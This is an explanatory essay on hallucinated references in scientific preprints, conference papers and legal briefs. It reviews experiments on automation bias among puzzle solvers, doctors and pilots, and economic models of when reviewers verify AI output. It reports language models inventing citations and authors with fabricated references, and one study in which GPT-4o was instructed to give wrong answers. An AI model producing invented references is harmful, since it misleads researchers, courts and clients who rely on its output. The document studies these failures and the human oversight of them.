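Moderators screen preprints before they appear on arXiv, with the help of automated tools. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that hallucinated references were about 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts. They estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references still passed moderation.

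The other 21.2% is a poor measure of how well moderators check references, because that is not really their job. They probably stopped most of these fabrications only because they rejected the papers for other flaws.

Journals provide a better test, since they send papers to expert reviewers. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. They report that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

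To get a sense of what this means for a single reader, suppose that three people read each paper, that they work independently, and that each has the same chance of missing a fabricated reference. The chance that all three miss it is then the individual chance multiplied by itself twice. For the result to be 85.3%, each reader has to miss about 94.8%:

**0.948 × 0.948 × 0.948 ≈ 0.853**

Each reader would therefore catch only about 5% of fabrications. If readers recognised 95% of the fabrications they looked up, this catch rate would mean they checked only about 5.4% of references. The average bioRxiv preprint in the audit had about 80 references, so readers would be checking four or five per paper, roughly what one might expect from a reviewer who occasionally looks up an unfamiliar title.

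Real reviewers probably don't catch fabrications independently, since those in the same field may know the same papers and be suspicious of the same references. If all three always caught the same fabrications, each would catch 14.7%, the same as the group. If they never caught the same one, each would catch 4.9%. Both rates are low, but they differ by a factor of three, so the group's rate is a poor guide to any one reviewer's.

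The calculation also treats every reference that disappeared as one the readers caught. An author may have noticed the problem without help, an editor may have found it during production, or someone may have cut the paragraph for an unrelated reason. On the other hand, all 2,241 preprints were eventually published in journals, so the figures omit any cases where reviewers noticed invented references and the journal rejected the paper because of them. Some of the unmatched references may also be real works that the catalogues missed, which nobody had reason to remove.

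Zhao and colleagues found markedly fewer hallucinated references in the most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals and markedly more in the least prestigious tenth, but no clear trend among the journals in between.

Reviewers who study language models also miss fabricated references. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, three to five researchers review each paper. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025, and its staff checked what the software flagged. They found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed these references and found that about two-thirds were complete inventions. Roughly a quarter mixed real and false details, for example by crediting real authors with a paper they had not written.

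Ansari argues that the fabrications went unnoticed because they were plausible in several ways at once. That may be true of some, such as a reference with a working link to an unrelated paper. But one listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another named John Smith and Jane Doe. A reviewer could have suspected those without looking anything up. The simplest explanation is that nobody read the reference lists closely. GPTZero's scan can't confirm this, because it covered only accepted papers and could not show how many fabrications reviewers had already made authors remove.

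Conferences on language processing had the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every 2024 and 2025 paper from three of them, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and found at least one fabricated reference in nearly 300. According to Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, 20 of these papers were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Badalova and Mayr report that for ACL 2026, a check specifically of the references in final versions found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers that reviewers had let through. The check caught these papers before publication, much as the *Lacey* lawyers found their errors once a judge had ordered them to look.

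Denny and colleagues' own audit shows how much work such a check can involve. They compared references in computing education papers with the records of the publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, and examined 828 where the authors did not seem to match. In 229 of these, the mismatch came from an error in the publisher's record rather than in the paper. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if they could prove that it contained false information. They confirmed 3 such references in the field's main conference for 2025 and 17 for 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

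### Whether the authors had checked

Authors can check a paper's references before any reviewer sees it. Comparing the references that AI systems produce with those that end up in print might indicate how often they do. In experiments from 2023 to 2025 that Zhao and colleagues cite, language models hallucinated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) mentions a test in which GPT-4 invented 18% of its references and the older GPT-3.5 invented 55%. In the archives, the share was between about 0.2% and 1.9%. This difference may suggest, but does not establish, that authors remove the great majority of fabrications before they submit a paper.

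The comparison doesn't support this, because most references in the archives never came from an AI system. The share of hallucinated references in print depends on three things:

**share in print = share of references taken from AI × share of those that are invented × share of inventions that nobody removes**

The arXiv figure of 0.39% doesn't show what share of fabricated references people removed, because nobody knows how many references authors take from AI. If AI systems invent 20% of the references they supply, and authors took 2% of their references from AI, then the authors and everyone who handled the papers after them removed almost none of the fabrications. If authors took 10% of their references from AI, about 80% of the fabrications were removed, and if they took 40%, about 95% were.

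The 20% figure is also uncertain, because experimenters often ask a model for references on a set topic, while an author may use a tool that searches the web and invents far fewer. If the tool invented only 2% of its references, authors could get a fifth of their references from it, remove none of the invented ones, and still produce the rate seen on arXiv.

Looking at who makes these mistakes gives better clues. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated references had published 27% to 73% less before 2023 than those on similar papers, depending on the archive. Experienced researchers may be better at recognising that a paper supposedly from their field doesn't exist, as Rudge did when he read the Deloitte report. They may also use AI less to find references, or already have a collection of papers to cite.

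The rate also falls sharply as the number of authors rises. This is some of the only large-scale evidence that extra readers might help, and it contrasts with the impression left by *Lacey*, where several lawyers relied on one another and nobody checked. But a larger team differs from a single author in other ways too. For instance, it may have a member who manages the references with dedicated software. The audit was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

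### Citations before AI

Research suggests that even long before ChatGPT, many authors did not check their references. In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate what share of the people citing a paper had the original. A well-known physics paper had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained an error such as a wrong page number. There were only 45 distinct errors, and the most common one appeared 78 times. It is very unlikely that 78 people independently made the same typing mistake, so most of them must have copied the reference from someone else's list. Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that the first person to make each mistake had the original paper and that those who repeated it did not. This puts the share who had the original at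 45 out of 196, or 23%, and their fuller mathematical model gave a similar answer.

The method's obvious weakness is that people can read a paper and still copy its reference from another list to save typing. The estimate also depends on how people cited one famous paper. It is much safer to conclude that copying references without looking at the original was common than that exactly four-fifths of authors had not read what they cited. Reading a paper also doesn't guarantee an accurate citation. Denny and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of computing education research, which found that authors did not always accurately represent the conclusions of the papers they cited.

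Before language models, whoever first wrote down a reference usually had the paper, so anyone who copied it, even with the wrong page number, was still citing something real. Nonexistent works could therefore be rare even if authors and reviewers hardly ever looked anything up. A language model can produce a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, and copying then spreads the fabrication. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS fabrications to an early version of a different paper. He thinks a language model learned it from there, though the authors could also have copied it themselves. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of untraceable works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. An author who searches for one of these titles will get a result and may conclude that the work exists.

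If people rarely checked references before 2022, the fabrications in print are poor evidence that AI makes careful reviewers careless, since few reviewers may have been checking carefully before. This history is more worrying for institutions that judge their review by its past results. A journal could publish for decades with hardly any invented references and credit its reviewers, when the actual reason was that human authors almost never invented any.

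## Experiments on whether incentives, warnings and training make people check

Counts and audits show that people let fabricated citations through, but not what would have made them check. Finding that out requires giving one group a reason to check and comparing it with a group given none. Researchers have done this with puzzle solvers, students, doctors and pilots rather than with lawyers preparing real filings. In most of the experiments, participants had everything they needed to discover that the machine was wrong.

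### Wrong answers to short puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Everyone answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents. Adding up the prices exposes the mistake, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

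In Study 1, one group of 121 people worked alone, and another 238 people could choose to open a chat window connected to GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT used at the time. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People were free to reject its answers.

People who could use the AI opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They got 71.0% of the questions right when the AI was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone.

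It would be a mistake to read the 79.8% as the share of people whom the AI misled, since many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Wrong answers from the AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the questions where it was wrong, but they could only affect people who had opened the chat, which happened on 52.8% of those questions:

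**14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27**

For every 100 times someone opened the chat and found a wrong answer, people gave about 27 fewer right answers than they would have without the AI. If they would have scored 45.8% alone, like everyone else, that is about six in ten of the answers they would have got right.

People with access to the AI still scored slightly better than those who worked alone, averaging about 51%, even though the model was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a machine can be sensible. But a lawyer who signs a filing, unlike someone trying to solve as many puzzles as possible, is there to stop errors, and a good average does not excuse citing an invented case.

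Access to the AI also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people who worked alone, and their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after every question, they were about as sure of their answers when the AI had been wrong as when it had been right. So asking reviewers how sure they are would be a poor way to find out whether the AI had misled them.

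Study 2 tested time pressure on 485 people, giving some 30 seconds per question and the rest as long as they liked. Those with the time limit got fewer questions right, but they accepted 72.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for those without one. Lack of time, which office workers often blame for skipped checks, therefore can't be the main reason people accepted wrong answers to these puzzles.

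These averages combine people who behaved very differently. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and their accuracy did not depend on whether the AI was right. Across the studies, people who said they trusted AI were more likely to be misled, and people who scored well on a short reasoning test were less likely.

### Pay, feedback and high stakes

Study 3 tested whether incentives and feedback would help. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave 238 of them a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer, along with entry into a $20 lottery. They also told these participants immediately after each question whether their answer was correct. The other 212 received neither the incentives nor the feedback.

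People who had money at stake and a running record of their mistakes rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. This is good evidence that people don't inevitably accept whatever a machine tells them, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

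Much of the improvement probably came from people working harder on the puzzles in general. Each participant answered one question without the AI, and the group with pay and feedback scored 64.2% on it, against 42.4% for the others. When the AI was wrong, the two groups scored 45.5% and 30.7%. In relative terms, each group was therefore a little under 30% less accurate with wrong advice than without AI. The unaided scores are uncertain by about six points either way, since each person answered only one such question, but pay and feedback seem to have made people better at the puzzles without making them proportionally less vulnerable to bad advice.

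Shaw and Nave always gave the pay and the feedback together, so their results can't show which one mattered. This matters for lawyers, who face penalties but rarely get quick feedback. A participant who accepted a wrong answer found out within seconds and could be more careful on the next question, whereas a lawyer who files an invented case may not hear about it for weeks, if ever. If the feedback caused most of the improvement in Study 3, larger fines would improve citation checking less than the doubled rejection rate suggests.

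Making the task feel serious does not guarantee good judgment either. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 and 423 participants, who were reminded that mistakes could mean killing children. In each trial, participants saw eight aerial images for less than a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

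The participants' first judgments were right in 72.1% of trials in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but when it disagreed, they changed their judgments 58.3% and 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%.

The participants had no way to check their answers, because the symbol had gone and they could not look at it again. They were only about 55% confident in their first judgments, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Someone who is that unsure and thinks the robot is more capable has a fair reason to switch. Holbrook and colleagues showed how readily people defer when they are unsure, which is worrying for tasks that nobody can verify in time, but a lawyer who doubts a citation can look it up in a database.

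### Warnings and short lessons

Chi Vu and colleagues at Boston University tested whether warnings make students check ChatGPT's work. According to Scientific American, they told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for both kinds of task. Students who had read the warning about summaries were significantly more likely to verify its work on that task. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and few students verified the answers.

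This experiment gives direct evidence about how often people check, because the researchers recorded whether participants verified the output as well as whether they accepted it. It also shows that the same kind of message can work on one task and fail on another. Some participants explained that they already trusted AI with mathematics. Others blamed the time limits, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines. Vu concluded that "awareness alone isn't enough".

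Checking a summary against its source is much like checking a citation, so the successful half of the experiment is encouraging for lawyers. The result can be consistent with the steep rise in American lawyer cases in 2025, when the warnings were already well known, because lawyers were also using AI more. The warnings may have raised the checking rate even though the number of unchecked citations grew.

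In two experiments with 1,223 people, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* tested an advance warning against a misleading AI-generated article. The warning lowered people's trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. Correcting the misinformation afterwards did reduce that influence, but only the warning and the correction together removed it entirely. Similarly, in *Lacey*, general guidance did not prevent the false citations, but an e-mail naming two of them got those two corrected.

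Teaching people how language models work might do more than a warning, because they could then judge for themselves when to be careful. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent a little over four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. The others read only a short general introduction. All of them then saw ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong, to eight mathematics puzzles meant for children about five years younger.

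Students who had read the full text accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8% of the right answers, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers can detect this problem by subtracting how often people accept wrong advice from how often they accept right advice. Someone who ignores the quality of the advice scores zero, and a perfect reviewer scores 100. Rejection rates alone can't show the problem, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error.

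| Experiment | Group | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | Everyone with AI | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
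| Shaw and Nave, Study 3 | Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |
| Puppart and Aru | General introduction only | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Puppart and Aru | Full text about ChatGPT | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The rows are best compared within each study, because Shaw and Nave counted only people who chose to open the chat, while Puppart and Aru showed every student the AI's answer. Pay and feedback produced by far the largest improvement. The negative figure for people with 30 seconds per question may be due to chance, since Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how well people told right advice from wrong.

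The Estonian experiment had only 17 and 19 students in its two groups, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier studies with better results. In Morrill and Noetel's study, a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake. In Chiang and Yin's study, people relied less on wrong advice after reading a short caution that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. Short lessons therefore sometimes help, but nobody has a good explanation of when they do.

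Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. They rejected 69 wrong answers in all and then solved only 22 of those puzzles. Failing to find the right answer would matter less for citations, because a lawyer who can't find a case can leave it out.

### Doctors with faulty advice

Puzzle solvers and students have no professional training in the task, so experts might do better. The most direct test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. It tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. That is far more instruction than the Estonian students had, and probably more than most lawyers get.

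Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the usual reference material and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received its unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

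Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with an uncertainty range of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was also right more often in the error-free group, by 18.3 points after adjustment.

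These averages cover all six cases, though only three had errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the whole difference came from half of the cases, and the loss on each flawed case was twice the average:

**14.0 × 6 ÷ 3 = 28 points**

For the leading diagnosis, the same calculation gives about 37 points.

Part of this loss comes from missing good advice rather than from following bad advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations from ChatGPT. No group worked without AI. If unaided doctors would have scored well below 84.9%, the errors did less damage than the difference between the groups. The trial also can't show that the course was useless, because everyone had taken it, but doctors were still misled by wrong recommendations after 20 hours of training.

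Other research indicates that bad advice can make professionals less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals whose accuracy fell significantly below their own baseline when the AI was wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Pictures explaining the AI's recommendation did not remove the effect. Such an explanation comes from the same system as the mistake, so it isn't independent evidence.

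The EDPS's example of radiologists reading mammograms provides the best comparison between levels of experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the system's first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists with little experience rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

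Experienced radiologists correctly rated more than twice the share of mammograms that less experienced ones did when the software's advice was wrong, but the two groups did almost equally well when the advice was right. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the software got right could not tell which group was better at catching the software's errors.

People may also find it hard to learn from their own experience of using AI. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students early in their training. With AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. This makes the feedback in Shaw and Nave's Study 3 look more valuable, because people could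 not easily have worked out that information themselves.

Some of this deference is not specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which all the advice came from people, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. The same general readiness to accept a colleague's work may explain why LoDuca trusted Schwartz and Vahedy trusted Copeland's outline. If so, rules that make people suspicious only of AI would not have helped either of them.

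### Pilots, accountability and a second crew member

Psychologists tested several of these remedies in aviation long before language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength and duration of automation bias appear to depend partly on accountability.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they had felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

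The second finding is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots might both check more and feel more responsible, in which case telling pilots they are responsible would not make them check more. The first finding suggests that signatures and certifications may not work well either, because they also impose accountability from outside. LoDuca, for example, signed under penalty of perjury without opening any of the cases.

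Accountability worked better on students than on professional pilots. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may already have felt so accountable that an experimenter's instruction added little. The same could be true of lawyers, who work under professional duties every day.

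In the study of pilots, the pilots also tended to remember seeing signals they would have expected to see, even though those signals had never appeared. A lawyer who swears to a court that a citation "checked out" might likewise sincerely but wrongly remember checking it.

Airliners have two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs of students with students working alone. The pairs were just as likely as the lone students to miss problems that the automation had not flagged and to follow its wrong instructions. The partners must therefore have tended to miss the same problems, or one must have relied on the other, as the lawyers in *Lacey* did.

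The researchers also trained some of the students to recognise automation bias. Training reduced commission errors, the kind that includes citing an invented case because a chatbot supplied it, but not omission errors. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found the bias in professional two-person crews too, but neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify had an effect.

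A second person may still be useful. Both members of a crew watched the same instruments with the same goal, and unlike Avianca's lawyers, neither had anything to gain by proving the other wrong.

### From the laboratory to the office

Unlike court records, experiments can establish causes. Shaw and Nave decided at random which questions would get a wrong answer, so the advice, rather than differences between people or puzzles, caused the gap in accuracy between the two conditions (71.0% and 31.5%). For the same reason, we can be confident that combining pay with feedback made people reject more wrong answers.

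The size of these effects outside the laboratory is much less certain. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". He and Nave plan to study the same behaviour in real medical, legal and educational settings.

Most participants in the puzzle experiments were not professionals and had little to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified nine earlier studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine had used online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The survey suggests that many participants had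 no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

The mammogram experiment is a strong counterexample, since its participants were radiologists doing a familiar task. But no patient's treatment depended on their ratings. A $5,000 penalty is a far stronger incentive than 20 cents if the person expects to get caught, and researchers can't estimate its effect by extrapolating from the smaller sum.

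The participants were also solving problems or diagnosing cases, usually without being told to review the AI's work. Someone whose job is to find errors might look harder. But a lawyer may have 27 citations to look up at the end of a long day, which is more work than checking a puzzle that takes a minute or two.

Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret, but some of it is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that supported referrals from primary care to specialists. It compared the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. The two sets of notes were barely distinguishable, so the doctors were evidently not copying the AI's assessments wholesale. But the trial did not include planted errors, so it can't show how many the doctors would have caught.

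The biggest difference between laboratory experiments and office work is how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the puzzle experiments and in half of the cases given to the doctors who received flawed advice. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 got fewer than 7% of its case citations wrong.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a more realistic error rate. Pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI, and the model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 93 of those 120 (78%), the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. People accepted almost the same share of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's Study 1.

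But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also made a wrong diagnosis without the AI. The AI changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only the other 12, or about one observation in 440. The risk was much higher when the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right without it. The unaided diagnosis was wrong in at least 81 of the 120 observations, so it was right in at most 39, and the AI turned 12 of those, or at least 31%, into errors. The total harm was small because the AI was rarely wrong, but the pathologists were not good at resisting its errors when they occurred.

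Rare errors would also weaken feedback, the remedy that worked best in the laboratory. A participant in Study 3 who opened the chat on every available question would have seen about three wrong answers out of six, and feedback would quickly have shown that the AI was unreliable. At the pathology model's error rate, a person would see one wrong answer in about 44. The other 43 rounds of feedback would confirm that accepting the AI's answer was right, which could teach people to stop checking. Researchers have studied this danger separately.

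## Models of when a reviewer checks, and tests of them

If a lawyer's AI tool is nearly always right, two hours spent checking its citations will usually turn up no errors. Economists have worked out when a self-interested person would check anyway, which bears on two premises of the argument from citations: that the check is easy and that reviewers have strong reasons to get it right. Even an easy check can take more of a reviewer's time than it is worth to them.

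### What a check costs and what it saves

Take a reviewer who cares only about money. Skipping the check costs this person nothing unless the document contains an error and someone else exposes it. The reviewer therefore checks when

**p × d × L > c**

Here p is the chance that the document contains an error, d is the chance that someone exposes an error that gets through, L is the reviewer's loss if that happens, and c is the cost of checking everything. The left side is the expected loss from not checking, assuming a full check catches every error.

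Suppose, for illustration, that a brief has thirty citations and each takes four minutes to look up. A full check takes two hours, which costs $600 at $300 an hour. If p is 0.3, d is 0.3 and L is $50,000, the expected loss is $4,500, so checking pays. If a better AI model cuts p to 0.03, the expected loss falls to $450, and the reviewer stops checking.

More errors then reach the court than before. With the old model, 30 briefs in 100 contained an error, but the reviewer corrected all 30. With the better model, only 3 in 100 contain an error, but all 3 reach the court uncorrected.

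| AI model | Reviewer's loss if exposed | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? | Briefs filed with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (p = 0.3) | $50,000 | $4,500 | $600 | Yes | 0 in 100 |
| Better (p = 0.03) | $50,000 | $450 | $600 | No | 3 in 100 |
| Old (p = 0.3) | $3,000 | $270 | $600 | No | 30 in 100 |
| Better (p = 0.03) | $3,000 | $27 | $600 | No | 3 in 100 |

The $3,000 in the last two rows is the median Vaquill calculated from the 158 entries for American lawyers in Charlotin's database that list a dollar amount. Some of those amounts are legal fee awards rather than penalties, and the other 429 entries for American lawyers list no amount. With a loss that small, checking was never worthwhile, even with the old model. But L also includes lost clients, a damaged reputation and sometimes a suspension, so the true loss could be much higher. The largest amount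 Vaquill found was about $110,000, and a Colorado lawyer served a 90-day suspension in 2023.

The last two rows also show that a better AI model increases errors only if people were checking beforehand. If nobody was, filed errors fall from 30 in 100 to 3. The reviewer must also have recognised more than 90% of errors, because one who recognised only 90% would have let 3 in 100 through with the old model, the same number as with the better model and no checking. The evidence that authors and peer reviewers rarely looked up references even before ChatGPT suggests that, in science at least, better models will probably reduce the number of fabrications in print.

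In Liu and colleagues' test, the best version of ChatGPT from mid-2024 got 1.23% of its case citations wrong. If errors were independent, a brief with thirty such citations would have a 31% chance of containing at least one error, close to the 0.3 in the example. For p to fall to 0.03, a model could get only about one citation in a thousand wrong. At GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, 87% of such briefs would contain an error. A lawyer with $50,000 at stake who filed GPT-5.1's citations unchecked was therefore making a bad bet, unless exposure was very unlikely.

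However, a reviewer's behaviour depends on what they believe p to be. If they believe it is zero, as Schwartz did, their expected loss is zero however large the penalty.

The model also assumes that a reviewer checks every citation or none, which makes skipping the check look more sensible than it often is. A spot check is worth the reviewer's time when errors cluster. About nine of the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief had something wrong with them, so a lawyer who picked three at random would have had a 72% chance of hitting at least one. Those three lookups would take twelve minutes and cost $60 at $300 an hour. Even with the better AI model, they would save about $324 in expected losses if errors clustered as they did in *Lacey* and finding one led to a full check. But if a faulty brief had just one bad citation among thirty, three lookups would find it only a tenth of the time and save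 $45, which is less than they cost.

### Losses that fall on other people

L excludes losses to the client, the opponent and the court. In *Ibach*, the court dismissed the clients' appeal. Charlotin lists two Israeli decisions from January 2026 in which lawyers had cited an invented case. In one, the court dismissed the claim, and in the other, it refused to award legal costs to the winning side.

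Suppose an error in a brief costs other people an average of $25,000. With the better AI model, an unchecked brief then costs them $750 on average, which is more than the $600 cost of checking it. The reviewer still skips the check, because it costs more than their own expected loss of $450.

Courts could close this gap by raising penalties, but they would have to keep raising them as AI improved. If p is 0.03 and d is 0.3, checking is worthwhile only when L is above about $67,000. If p fell to 0.003, L would have to be above about $670,000. Courts also reduce penalties for lawyers who promptly admit their errors, as several of the orders that Vaquill quotes show. This encourages lawyers to correct the record, but it also lowers the penalty for not having checked.

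A lawyer's own c also depends on the fee arrangement. A lawyer who bills by the hour can charge the client for the two hours, so c may be close to zero, but a lawyer on a fixed fee bears the whole $600.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches similar conclusions with a more detailed model. A worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI system and verify the result, or hand it over without verifying. Verification is useful only when the AI is wrong, so its value falls in proportion to the error rate. In the paper's worked example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If that rose to 95%, the error rate would fall from 35% to 5%, and a worker would need seven times the checking skill before any verification was worthwhile.

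In this model, a small difference in skill can suddenly switch a worker's best choice between verifying carefully and not verifying at all. Huang and colleagues also find that AI makes good verifiers more valuable to their employers, while other workers delegate too much to it and do worse work. Neither result depends on workers being biased.

Employers who try to fix this with bonuses face a similar problem. Suppose that careful review takes $2 worth of effort per task and always catches the AI's errors. If the AI is wrong once in ten tasks, a worker needs a bonus of at least $20 per correct answer to make the effort worthwhile, because nine times out of ten the answer would have been correct anyway. If the AI is wrong once in a hundred tasks, the bonus must be at least $200. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that pays only for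 accuracy, the payment needed grows without limit as errors become rarer, though some schemes may slow the increase.

Yin and colleagues build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, managers may respond by delaying the use of better AI, choosing less reliable systems, or relying entirely on AI and accepting occasional failures.

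The proof assumes that the employer can observe results but not effort. That is often true of reading or thinking, but less so of looking up citations, because a legal database can record which cases someone opened. A firm could require those lookups and pay for the time whether or not they turned up an error. Alternatively, Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors and paying people for finding them.

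### Searching for rare targets

These models describe what a self-interested person would do. They don't show whether real people become less vigilant as errors become rarer, but psychologists have studied a version of that question for two decades. In a typical experiment, people look through hundreds of images and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did (recounted in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

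The effect can be even larger for extremely rare targets. In a study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, people playing an airport-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners.

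In a leading explanation, Wolfe and Michael Van Wert propose that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one. For a reviewer, giving up sooner would lower the checking rate, as the decision model predicts. Wanting more evidence would lower the recognition rate, because the reviewer would look at an error and let it pass. The decision model does not include this second effect.

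The evidence for it is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so journals may have favoured striking results. The true average may therefore be lower, but the direction of the shift was very consistent.

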